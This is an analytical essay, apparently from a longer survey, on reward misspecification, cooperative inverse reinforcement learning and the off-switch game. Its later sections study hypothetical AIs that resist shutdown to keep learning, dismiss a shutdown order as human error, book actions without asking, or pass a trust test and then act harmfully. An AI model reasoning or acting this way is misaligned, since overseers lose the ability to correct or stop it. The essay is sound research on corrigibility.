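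Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation with both noisy and noiseless labels. The theorem explains why the gain levels off, but not why it would fall. In their model, the true reward stays near its limit however large K becomes, provided the proxy is well chosen. The same happens in the flat example when every error is equally large.

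In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. Aouad and colleagues' budget and Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule do provide a stopping point, but the budget requires p and a model of how errors arise, and the stopping rule requires θ. For human values, a designer would have to know a good deal about the true reward to supply either. Maier and colleagues also claim that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, but this has less support. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments the true reward usually didn't fall, although results from their random proxies may not apply to real ones.

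### What carries over to inverse reinforcement learning

None of these measurements used a reward that an algorithm inferred by watching people act. The IRL experiments by Shah et al. and Freedman et al. show how much reward an AI loses when it optimises fully, but not whether it would have lost less by optimising less.

| Work | Source of the optimised reward | What carries over to IRL |
|---|---|---|
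| Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues | Reward models trained on comparisons | That gains can level off or reverse, but not the formulas or budgets |
| Fluri and colleagues | Any learned reward, with a separate theorem for comparisons | The general results, for any reward that is accurate only on average over the data |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Random mixtures | The geometry and the stopping rule, but not the 19.3% |
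| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Any reward that omits an attribute | The whole theorem, if its conditions hold |
| Marklund and colleagues | Any reward that mixes means with ends; comparisons for the theorems on learning | The damage, if IRL makes the same mistake |

IRL might do worse than learning from comparisons because developers can choose which answers people compare, including bad ones, whereas someone who is good at a task rarely demonstrates bad behaviour. The states and actions of bad policies are then almost absent from the data, which is the situation in Fluri and colleagues' negative result. But IRL might also do better, because many IRL algorithms describe the reward with a few known features. Such a reward can't give a high score to one strange action without also changing its scores for ordinary ones, so there is less room for hidden errors. This helps only if the list of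 features is complete, and a short list is more likely to leave something out.

### When more optimisation does no harm

Optimising an imperfect reward isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no damage. The paper also cites work that found several possible curves besides the rise and fall, including steady improvement and immediate decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n sampling, but the constant-error example shows that this can't be true for every imperfect proxy. Using an economic model, Gans (2026) similarly finds in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*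 that RLHF improves welfare if the objective is stable and matches what people want, and can amplify the error if it doesn't.

More optimisation is harmless, or its harm is limited, under any of these conditions:

- The inferred reward ranks every policy the AI could carry out in the same order as the true reward. Potential shaping, rescaling and a constant error all preserve this order in the environment where the AI acts.
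- The AI optimises a correct Bayesian average. A wider search can still turn out badly in a particular case, but it doesn't lower the expected true reward.
- The average error is below Fluri and colleagues' bound for the rarest state and action. The true reward may still fall, but the regret stays below the chosen limit.
- The designer knows a true upper limit on the angle between the rewards, and the AI stops when Karwowski and colleagues' rule tells it to.
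- The AI leaves everything that the inferred reward omits exactly as it was, and the inferred reward is correct as long as those things don't change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, but they admit that it is hard to make an AI leave a long and unknown list of things alone.
- The proxy contains the attributes that matter most to the person at the moment, relative to what they cost, and the AI gives up other things only as far as it needs to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy then also improve the true value. As the AI changes the world, other attributes start to matter more, and the person has to stop it or give it a new proxy before that happens.

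## What does cooperation between human and AI repair?

Several of the conditions that make optimisation harmless are easier to meet if the person can correct the AI while it works. CIRL allows this because the person can teach the AI through her actions and the AI can ask when it isn't sure.

CIRL also changes the AI's goal. An AI that runs IRL once and optimises the result treats its estimate of the person's reward as the goal, so it has no reason to look for errors in that estimate. In CIRL, the goal is the person's true reward, and the AI revises its estimate whenever she does something informative.

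How much this helps depends on how often she gets to respond. The office worker prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9) but makes two staples out of habit. If the robot then makes 90 staples at once, she is 72 units worse off than with 90 paperclips. If it made ten at a time and she could respond after each batch, the first batch would leave her only 8 units worse off. But the robot must also be able to revise its estimate of θ. If it treats her as an infallible expert and she now makes two paperclips, the only value of θ that fits both of her actions is exactly 0.5, so it can never learn that she prefers paperclips. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality would also return to an estimate of 0.5, but more paperclips from her would raise it further.

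Asking a question often takes less of the user's time than waiting for a correction. If the commuter's AI doesn't know whether she minds changing trains, and knowing would save her 2 minutes a day on average, asking is worthwhile from the first booking even if she needs one minute to answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the cooperative game to language-model assistants that can ask clarifying questions. The assistant needs a model of how users reply, and its decisions are optimal only for users who fit that model. To make the tests more realistic, the paper uses simulated users who differ from the assistant's model of them.

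### Teaching in the office

The office example shows why a person might act differently when she knows the robot is learning. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up only 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each.

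This works even if the robot doesn't expect her to teach. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so a robot that assumes she is an expert infers that θ is 0.5. That estimate is wrong, but by acting on it the robot still does what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general point as Theorem 3. Let π^E be the expert's policy and br(π) the best response to a policy π. There are games in which

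br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

The inner br(π^E) is the policy of a robot that runs IRL because it assumes the human will behave as an expert. The outer br is the human's best response to that robot, which the theorem shows may not be expert behaviour. A robot that relies on IRL's assumption can therefore give people a reason to depart from expert behaviour.

How far she should deviate depends on the combined value of what she and the robot make. Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each from her and 50 of each from the robot are worth 51. Comparing these totals, and doing the same for paperclips, shows that she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). The robot's best reply to one of each is still 50 of each, so neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

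Averaged over all values of θ, teaching recovers about 0.27 of the 0.28 units lost when she acts as an expert. The gain is small because an accurate expert already tells the robot most of what it needs. Teaching does not help the woman who makes staples out of habit. A robot that reads her two staples as deliberate teaching lowers its estimate of θ from 0.25 to 0.22 and becomes even more confident in a wrong estimate.

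### Teaching on a larger map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in their grid simulation, where the human steered the robot first and it later had to manage alone from a random starting point. Finding the best way to teach exactly would take too long, so they used an approximation. The simulated human picked the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path contains, φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see on average from somebody with the true θ, and η is the weight she gives to teaching. The first term is her own reward. The second makes the path typical of her values as a whole, so that it doesn't only show the robot her favourite spot.

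The simulation used 500 sampled reward functions with either 3 or 10 features, and the robot always used maximum entropy IRL. Instructive paths led to lower regret than expert paths, and the rewards inferred from them were closer to the true ones. The instructive paths visited both areas of high reward, while the expert paths stayed at the best spot.

They then varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate level. At either extreme, the robot expects the same paths under many different reward functions, so the human can't show it which one is hers.

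The teacher in these simulations knew her reward exactly and which algorithm the robot was using, so the results show how much a well-informed teacher can achieve, but not whether ordinary people teach like this.

Sometimes a human can teach an AI their goal without doing the task any worse. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of games in which several actions are equally good for the task, which limits what an AI can infer if it assumes people only pursue the task. If both sides expect teaching, the human's choice among these actions can identify the goal in one step. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

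### What the two players must share

CIRL drops the assumption that people act as though nobody were learning from them, but it adds others. The human and the AI must start with the same prior over reward functions, and the true reward must be in it. Bayesian updating can correct a prior that gives the true reward too little probability, but not one that gives it zero probability. In an interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that many failures in theory, and in his view in practice, come from missing features. He gave the example of a social network that measures how much people use it but not how much they regret using it. A user can't teach such a system about regret, because it will treat everything she does as evidence about the features it has.

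The reward must also stay fixed, and the human must know it from the start. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that these two conditions are in tension. If θ is how a person feels from day to day, she may know it, but it changes. If θ is what is good for her overall, it may be fixed, but she probably doesn't know it. He and his colleagues later studied a version in which the person learns what she likes by trying things.

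Finally, the two players need a common convention for what actions mean. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue to ask for the red one works just as well if both players expect it. Each convention is an equilibrium, and the mathematics of the game doesn't determine which one the players will use.

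Two cooking games show how much the meaning of an action can depend on context. In Fisac and colleagues' game, the human wants soup or salad. She does nothing for a turn, and the robot concludes that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach to a salad. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar game in which the choice is between soup and a sandwich. In that game, doing nothing means she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes to soup.

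A person who paused only to think would send the wrong message in either kitchen. Hadfield-Menell described an extreme version to Filan, in which somebody ignores the maze she is in and uses her moves to spell out her reward function in binary. She can communicate almost anything this way, but if the AI decodes the moves differently, there is no limit to how badly it can do. A small mismatch could even make it minimise her reward.

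He contrasted this with ordinary demonstrations, which carry less information but rely only on people doing roughly what they want. In theory, this weaker assumption puts some limit on how bad the result can be. But the limit depends on the model of human behaviour, and Skalse and Abate's results show that it can fail even when the model gets the discount factor or the environment only slightly wrong.

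### Mistaking a literal person for a teacher

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach the robot has to decide which wrong assumption is safer. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal human, who simply pursues her reward, with a teaching human, who picks actions that inform the robot. The literal robot assumes people are literal, and the pragmatic robot assumes they teach.

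In one of their examples, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is being literal, puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two-thirds, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, is certain of it. If the literal robot is wrong about her, it is only less sure than it could be, but if the pragmatic robot is wrong about her, it has no grounds for its certainty and will never check.

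Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs always rank in the same order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

U is the payoff that the human and the robot share, H₀ and H₁ are the literal and the teaching human, and R₀ and R₁ are the literal and the pragmatic robot. Each inequality follows from a definition:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching human, so no other robot does better with her.
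2. The teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, since improving on literal behaviour is what makes her a teacher.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

A literal robot paired with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot paired with a literal person. The pragmatic robot could still do better on average if it gains more with teachers than it loses with everybody else. But a designer who wants the best worst-case result should choose the literal robot.

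Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid of tiles in three colours, each colour either safe or dangerous. Some earned money only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also earn whatever the learner earned. The second group often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles to make them stand out. Even with this group, the pragmatic robot was no better than the literal one at inferring which colours were safe, and the small difference favoured the literal robot.

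One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the model predicts. The literal model was a better fit for 30% of them. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, however, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

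Milli and Dragan found that a model blending literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's moves much more accurately, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no better. They prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring rewards. In their example, the better predictor matches the data exactly, and it is worse for inferring rewards only because the robot's prior is wrong in a way that the other model's errors happen to offset. Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 boring days shows that a better predictor can also be worse for inferring rewards for other reasons.

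### Teachers who make mistakes

The original method for solving CIRL also assumes that the human plays perfectly. It is slow because the planner must consider every rule the human could follow, where a rule gives one action for each possible θ. In a cooking game with four recipes and four actions for each player, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. Pairing each rule with each of the robot's four actions gives 1,024 combinations.

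Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the human knows θ. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate what each action is worth to her and doesn't need to search through her rules. The Bellman update, the step that works out the value of a plan from the values of what follows, becomes

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a | Q_H) Q_H(s, a),

where the sum runs over her actions a. Q_H(s, a) is the value to her of taking action a, given the robot's plan, and π_H is the probability that she takes it. These probabilities can describe a perfect human, a Boltzmann-rational one or some other pattern of error. With three recipes and two ingredients, the old method took 395 seconds to solve the game and the new one took 0.11.

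The designer still has to know the human's policy, π_H, including how noisy her choices are. Those choices must also depend on Q-values that account for the robot's future responses, so she has to foresee how the robot will interpret her. The human no longer has to be perfectly rational, but she and the robot still need a shared convention for interpreting her behaviour.

Fisac and colleagues, who had earlier solved the game for Boltzmann-rational humans, show that teaching helps little if the human is very erratic. With four recipes and β = 5, a teaching human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for IRL. With β = 1, which makes the human's choices noisier, the figures were 29% and 24%.

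Malik and colleagues also tested robots that had the wrong model of the human. The table shows how often the human and robot cooked the right meal when the robot expected one of two kinds of perfectly rational human.

| How the human actually behaves | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects literal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, perfectly rational | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 97% |
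| Literal, perfectly rational | 74% | 70% |
| Literal, Boltzmann-rational | 36% | 38% |

In this task, nearly all of the benefit comes from the human teaching, and hardly any comes from the robot expecting to be taught. But a literal robot that also assumed Boltzmann noise in the human's behaviour succeeded only 75% of the time when the human was teaching.

In a pilot study with 12 people, the CIRL robot clearly beat the IRL robot only on the hardest version of the task, with five recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred the CIRL robot. The researchers had told participants in advance which robot expected to be taught, so the study supplied part of the convention that people would otherwise have to work out for themselves.

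### An assistant that builds houses

Most of these games have a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to the video game Minecraft, where a human and an assistant build a house from blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each block that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns a point, and each wrong block loses one.

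A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

The assistant also needs simulated humans to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people. The table shows four of the models.

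| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 3 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero, near-optimal | 6.9 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded people | 1.9 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

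Assistants trained with either of the first two models performed worst when working with other simulated humans, which is evidence against relying on Boltzmann rationality in complex tasks. The models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants, although pure imitation predicted people's actions slightly better.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two others. One had learned to predict what a human would do next, like an autocomplete tool for programmers. They trained the other further to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF. They did not test full RLHF because it is hard to apply to this game. A simulated human needed 245 actions when building alone, about 240 with either of the other assistants and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house.

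Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When somebody removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

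This is good evidence that an AI can solve a large assistance game and be useful to real people, but much weaker evidence about misread values. The participants received a fixed goal from the researchers and could see it on the screen, so they had no false beliefs about what they wanted and no reason to change their minds. The reward counted only the blocks in the blueprint, so an assistant would score points for building the walls even if a participant enjoyed building them herself. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, which gave the assistant a suitable prior.

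A wrong guess also did little harm, because a misplaced block loses one point and anybody can remove it. The assistant couldn't do anything like turning a cupboard full of paperclips into staples, as the robot could. The experiment didn't measure what happens as optimisation pressure grows. The closest it came was comparing the trained assistant with and without its search procedure, and the two versions performed about equally well.

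Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They argue that this would reduce the incentive to deceive, because an assistant that deceived the simulated user would still be scored by a judge that has been given the task. But the judge's score is itself a proxy. The assistant would share the simulated user's goal only as far as the judge scored the task correctly, and stronger optimisation would push the assistant towards whatever the judge overrates.

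## Does uncertainty about values keep the AI correctable?

A person can correct an AI only if it lets her. An AI with a task has a reason to resist, because it usually can't finish the task once somebody switches it off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Supporters of CIRL hope that uncertainty about what the person wants will remove this reason. If she tries to switch the AI off, it can treat that as evidence that it is about to do something bad for her.

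### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. An AI is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. As in CIRL, the AI tries to maximise what she gets. It has three options:

- It can act at once without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U.
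- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it tells her its plan and waits. She then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the AI act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so the same is true on average:

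E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the AI is 99% sure she will like the plan, although the advantage is then small.

The result depends on her decision being linked to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would sometimes cancel a good action and sometimes a bad one, and the AI could always do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, because waiting lets the AI find out whether U is positive before anything irreversible happens.

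### How many mistakes the AI will tolerate

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The AI thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the AI asks first, there is a 60% chance she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

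Russell's example assumes that she never makes a mistake. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend it and are not his. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, however much is at stake. With probability 1 − e the AI gets the 18 as before. With probability e she approves exactly the bookings she should have rejected, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Asking is then worth

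18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

This is more than 10 only if e is below about 31%.

Now suppose the AI has learned more about her taste in hotels and thinks the booking is worth between −5 and 25. The average is still 10, but she can prevent much less harm, so the AI will ask her only if she makes far fewer mistakes. If it thinks the booking is worth between 5 and 15, it expects no harm for her to prevent, and any chance that she makes a mistake is a reason not to ask.

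| AI's belief about the booking | Value of booking at once | Value of asking | AI asks if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 − 10.8e | 4% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

In general, let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good for her, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. If the AI would otherwise act, it asks as long as

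e < L / (G + L).

Whether the AI stays correctable therefore depends on how much harm it thinks it might do, compared with the good. It can be very confident and still correctable. Suppose it is 99% sure that a plan is worth 10, but sees a 1% chance that the plan is worth −500. Its expected gain is G = 9.9 and its expected loss is L = 5, so it asks the human as long as she is wrong less than about 34% of the time.

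People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as Boltzmann rationality assumes. If the AI believes the value of booking the hotel lies between −40 and 60, then with β = 0.1, asking first is worth 16.5 on average. Booking without asking is worth 10, so the AI asks. If it believes the value lies between −5 and 25, booking without asking is still worth 10, but asking is worth only 8.4, so the AI books without asking.

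Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of human, assuming that the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The value of deferring, minus the value of the next best option, is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the AI act, π′(U) is how fast this probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the AI would have done by itself. The second term is what the AI would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term offsets that loss if the AI is uncertain and she is more likely to approve better actions. An AI that is certain of U has σ² = 0, so it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

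Sometimes an AI is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows well enough what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't tell whether the car is doing it.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was more willing to defer but less useful, because it was worse at picking actions to propose. The AI was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced the AI's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that adding uncertainty would be a poor safeguard for an AI with wide powers.

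### An AI that is sure of the wrong thing

The theorem assumes that the AI's belief about U is correct, given what it has observed. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In the paper's example, an AI can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmer types a plus instead of the minus.

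| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Its value to an AI with the wrong sign | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI is uncertain about θ, as CIRL recommends. But both values of θ make the risky action look better than the safe one, and better than shutting down, which is worth 0. The AI also assumes that the human makes a mistake up to 1% of the time, so if she orders it to shut down, it concludes that she has made a mistake and carries on. This is the case in the last row of the hotel table, where the belief contains no negative values. In 5% of games θ = 1 and the faulty AI loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so the human would be better off without the AI, whatever she does.

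The office robot that assumed the human was an expert can make the same mistake without any typing error. It believes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, so it calculates that turning her 100 paperclips into staples is worth between 0 and 100 to her, and it has no reason to ask first. The conversion actually leaves her 80 worse off.

The robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality also expected to gain 29 from the conversion, but it gave a 28% probability to her preferring paperclips. Asking her would be worth 40 if she always decided correctly, and the robot would ask as long as she was wrong less than about 22% of the time. If asked, she would say no and keep her paperclips. The robot has a reason to check with her because it allows for her past mistakes.

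However, the robot has to allow for the mistakes that were actually made. Carey expects similar trouble from a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate, and argues that such errors are realistic because designers will have to rely on many approximations. An off switch is supposed to work when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being right.

Other researchers had proposed a test for such errors, in which the AI obeys at first and later acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's instructions accurately. Carey describes an AI that would pass this test and still do harm. The AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same label. The human always asks for the good action, and the AI predicts the label perfectly. After the test, it carries out the bad action every time.

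Carey therefore suggests building the AI to obey a shutdown order directly, without weighing it against the human's inferred values. In the example, the human can then ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

But if a faulty AI can avoid the situations in which the off switch works, it will. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes a correctly working AI shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit. Carey would like a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the AI has a slight incentive to keep. He thinks this is feasible within CIRL, but he doesn't show how to build it.

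### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI decides only once. If it also has the option to keep learning, an objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute arises. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the objection with an AI that considers three possible reward functions equally likely. The AI starts to optimise one of them and sees its programmers walk towards the off switch. It concludes that this reward function must be wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right.

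Suppose an AI is unsure which of two reward functions is right. It could achieve 100 by optimising the right one, or 50 by dividing its efforts between the two. Without the AI, people would achieve 60, because they know what they want but are less capable. The AI then prefers to let them switch it off, since 60 is more than 50. However, it could stop them from switching it off, study them until it is 90% sure which reward function is right, and then optimise that one. If a wrong guess is worth nothing, this has an expected value of 90, so the AI resists being switched off.

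An AI that expects to learn more later has a reason to protect itself now. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to observe people, but not necessarily to obey them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no more reason to defer than an AI with a fixed goal.

Giving the AI uncertainty that no evidence could remove doesn't help either. Arbital points out that the AI would optimise the average of the remaining reward functions, as the office robot does with the mean of θ. If the programmers notice that the AI is learning in the wrong way and try to change its prior, the AI resists that too, because it evaluates the change with the prior it already has.

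Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People are horrified and try to switch it off, arguing that it should defer to them because they know which colour they like. The AI asks them, learns that their favourite colour is red, and carries on with red paperclips. It was uncertain about what people wanted, but every possibility it considered was terrible.

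### Would a fully informed AI need correcting?

A natural reply is that an AI doesn't need to be correctable once it has learned the true values. If it knows what the human wants and still refuses to let her switch it off, then switching it off would be a mistake by her own standards. On this view, the danger is that the AI learns the wrong values, and the problem of fully updated deference is not a separate danger.

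In his response to Yudkowsky, published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell proposes an AI that starts with a weak prior about what people want, one that rules out very little. Its beliefs converge gradually, and until they do, it acts cautiously and asks for permission. He objects that an AI that fills the universe with paperclips could exist only if somebody had given it a prior in which people certainly want that.

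The AI needs both a broad prior and a correct model of how a person's values affect her choices. If that model is wrong, more evidence can make the AI more confident of something false. The commuter's true reward function was in her AI's prior, but after she took the direct train twenty times out of habit, the AI put the odds that she dislikes changing trains at more than 13,000 to 1. If she objects the next time it books the direct train for a day, an AI with β = 0.1 treats this as one more noisy choice, and the odds fall only to about 8,000 to 1.

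Russell also argues that the AI's values needn't be perfect. If the prior excludes her true reward function but includes one that is 0.1% different, she might still get 99.9% of what she could have had, probably far more than she would achieve alone. This follows if the 0.1% refers to how much she loses, but not if it refers to how much the two reward functions differ. The AI that kept a student revising for ever had a reward function only about 3 degrees from the true one, yet it followed the worst possible policy.

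Yudkowsky doubts that anybody can currently write down a learning rule that would lead an AI close enough to human values. He thinks every rule that people know how to state would settle on an average so far from those values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He agrees that a correct rule would be simpler than a full description of human values, and that finding one would be progress. But an AI with such a rule would be safe because the rule was right, and it still wouldn't let anybody correct the rule if it were wrong.

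Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether the AI would resist being switched off while it is still learning. Russell says the plan to stay on and keep observing is itself an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. Unless the AI is certain that the plan is harmless, it has a reason to ask permission. Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't need to be certain. It stops learning when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the effort, and since it can predict this, it protects itself in advance.

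Russell is right about a rational human whose reward function is in the AI's prior. She would stop the AI from observing only if stopping it were better for her. With a human who makes mistakes, the AI compares everything it expects to achieve for her later, which would be lost if she wrongly switched it off, with the harm it thinks it might do by staying on. These are G and L in the hotel formula. A very capable AI that considers itself harmless has a huge G and a tiny L, so it tolerates almost no mistakes from her.

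According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The commuter's AI is close to that state, so this is a real possibility for an AI that learns from behaviour.

### Does ambiguity keep the AI uncertain?

Another reply is that an AI that learns from a person's behaviour may never become certain of her values, because several reward functions fit the same behaviour however long it watches. But this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to defer to her only if it can learn something from her decision.

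Uncertainty about values sometimes keeps the AI correctable. The two commuters behave identically under the old timetable but differ in how much they hate missing a connection. Under the new timetable, the faster service is 1 minute better than the direct train for one of them and 4 minutes worse for the other. An AI that thinks its user is equally likely to be like either one would book the direct train if it decided alone. Asking her about the faster service is worth half a minute more on average, since she approves it only if it is better for her. By the same arithmetic as for the hotel, asking is worthwhile only if her error rate is below 20%. The AI therefore has a reason to consult her once the ambiguity left by her past behaviour affects which train it should book.

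Ambiguity about how her choices relate to her values instead makes the AI less correctable. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a reading in which she always chooses the worst option fits her behaviour as well as the correct one does, so this uncertainty can last for ever. If the AI gives that reading a probability of 31% when it considers the hotel, it has no reason to ask her, because under that reading she would approve the bookings that are bad for her.

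Persistent ambiguity therefore helps if the AI's model of the human is right, so that the AI understands what her answer means, and if the AI's prior includes the reward functions that would make her say no. The AI must meet the same two conditions to learn the true values.

### What the theorem assumes about the AI

Neth examines what the theorem assumes about how an AI reasons. An AI defers in order to learn, so it has to value learning. The standard proof that free information never hurts, which I. J. Good published in 1967, applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

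A designer may have good reasons to build a different kind of AI. An AI that follows a decision theory with extra weight on the worst case sometimes avoids information because it might be misleading. An AI that uses ranges of probabilities, because it has too little data for exact ones, can also prefer not to learn.

Even an AI that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is so hard to compute that real systems only approximate it, and an advanced AI would know this about itself. Neth argues that any such doubt is enough to make the AI refuse free information in some situation. This defeats the claim that an AI will always defer, but it doesn't establish how often it would refuse.

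His other objection concerns a problem that would probably arise much more often. The AI may misunderstand what the human wants because it mishears her, or because she is lying, bargaining or deceiving herself. Suppose the AI thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the AI asks. But if the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%, it books without asking.

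With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, the AI in this example would still value hearing her opinion, as long as it could decide for itself afterwards. If she said no, it would think there was an 84% chance that she didn't want the hotel. It would book anyway, because booking gains 45 on average if she does want it and loses only 5 if she doesn't. The theorem about free information covers listening to her, but deferring also means giving her the decision.

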